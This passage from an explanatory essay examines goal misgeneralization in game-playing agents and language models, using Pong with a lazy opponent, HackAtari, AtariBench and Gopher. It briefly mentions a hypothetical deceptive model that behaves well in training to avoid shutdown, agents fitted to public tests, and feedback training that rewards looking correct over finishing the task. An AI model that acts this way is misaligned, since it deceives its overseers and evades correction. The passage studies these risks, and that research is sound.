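Failing against the lazy opponent is not evidence of intent or deception. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical deceptive model that knows its developers may shut it down, and so behaves well in training. A DQN agent's input doesn't indicate whether researchers are training or testing it, and the agent applies the same calculation in both cases.

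A pass shows only that an agent does not depend on the cue the researchers changed. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. If they had changed only the line's position, the agent would have passed, and they would not have learned that it was following the colour. Similarly, an agent that beats the lazy opponent might still depend on the exact colour of the ball.

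Researchers could also end up designing agents to suit the test. HackAtari has more than 224 changes across more than 33 games, or about seven per game, and all of them are public. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that as the collection becomes popular, agents may overfit to these changes and make it less useful for diagnosis. But they argue that if a game has enough variations, an agent that learns only on the original and still solves them all is probably aligned with the intended task.

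The requirement to train only on the original game rules out practice on the altered game, but a team could still try twenty network designs and publish the one that does best against the lazy opponent. Seven variations per game are too few to give much protection against this indirect fitting. Blüml and colleagues also recommend held-out test sets, and such sets can be kept secret. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tests models on ten popular games from the 1990s and keeps three of the titles secret. For Pong, a few unpublished opponent scripts would serve the same purpose.

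### Do the results apply to current general-purpose models?

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a language model, or of a vision-language model (which also takes images), against a lazy or hidden Pong opponent. In 2025, such a test would often have been pointless, because a model that never scores has almost no points to lose when the opponent changes. *VS-Bench* (2025) had vision-language models play ordinary Pong to three points, and many of them couldn't score even once, so the benchmark gives some credit for the number of steps a model survives.

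*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo et al., 2026) tested newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 20 unaltered Atari games, not including Pong. The game paused while the model chose its next moves. PPO agents, each trained on a single game, still ranked first in 14 of the 16 games where they were available. Developers have released stronger models since, so the gap may already be smaller.

Fu and colleagues found a mistake similar to the Pong shortcut. The models were also given earlier frames, which are usually a good guide to where things are now, and they sometimes described an old position as the current one. When the researchers asked again about positions a model had misjudged, the error persisted 39.3% of the time with the full history and 10.7% of the time with the current frame alone. Models also relied on outdated text. In the shooting game Assault, GPT-5.4 Mini kept firing upwards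 because an earlier message had reported a positive score. An AI judge attributed 22.4% of the observable failures of two weaker model set-ups to this kind of reliance on text, compared with 4.9% for two stronger ones.

A language model can also play Pong by writing a program. In *Memento 3* (2026), a model writes and revises a rulebook for the game, the system turns the rulebook into code, and the resulting player scores 21. The same model scores −19 when it has no memory and chooses each move directly. A person could read the rulebook to see whether the player gets the ball's position from the ball itself. If it does, a lazy opponent might make the player mispredict where the opponent will be and so aim badly, without stopping it from returning the ball.

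The general problem can also arise in larger networks. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training situations in which the intended goal and a proxy goal clearly conflict, and suppose training stops when the average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy meets this standard in training but fully pursues the proxy afterwards. In ordinary Pong, $\alpha$ is close to zero because the opponent never stops following the ball. A general-purpose model trains on far more varied material, but situations that separate two particular goals may still be rare.

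The theorem shows that such a policy can exist, but not that training will find it. The share of conflicting examples needed also varies. With standard training, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents needed about 10% in two environments but 1% in a third. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiments, 2% was enough to greatly improve the agents.

Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask for. When they then asked for $6 + 2$, it first asked "What's 6?" and correctly answered 8 only after being told. It behaved as if it had to ask at least one question first. This fits the narrow definition better than Pong does, because the correct answer shows that Gopher could still do the arithmetic. Gopher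 is an old model, however, and current models may well not make this mistake.

The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) raises the concern that training models on feedback to carry out long tasks may reward answers for appearing correct rather than for completing the task. A small difference between the intended and the learned objective could then affect many later actions before anyone notices. But if the feedback favours appearances, the reward is partly at fault, which is not the case in Pong.

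The size of the drop in Pong is therefore weak evidence of how often current models rely on shortcuts. Pong agents learned one game from its score alone, while a general-purpose model has learned from many sources and can be told in advance that the opponent will stand still. The experimental method transfers more easily. When testing Gopher, Shah and colleagues also removed a regularity from the examples, made the task easier and checked whether the model's behaviour still made sense.
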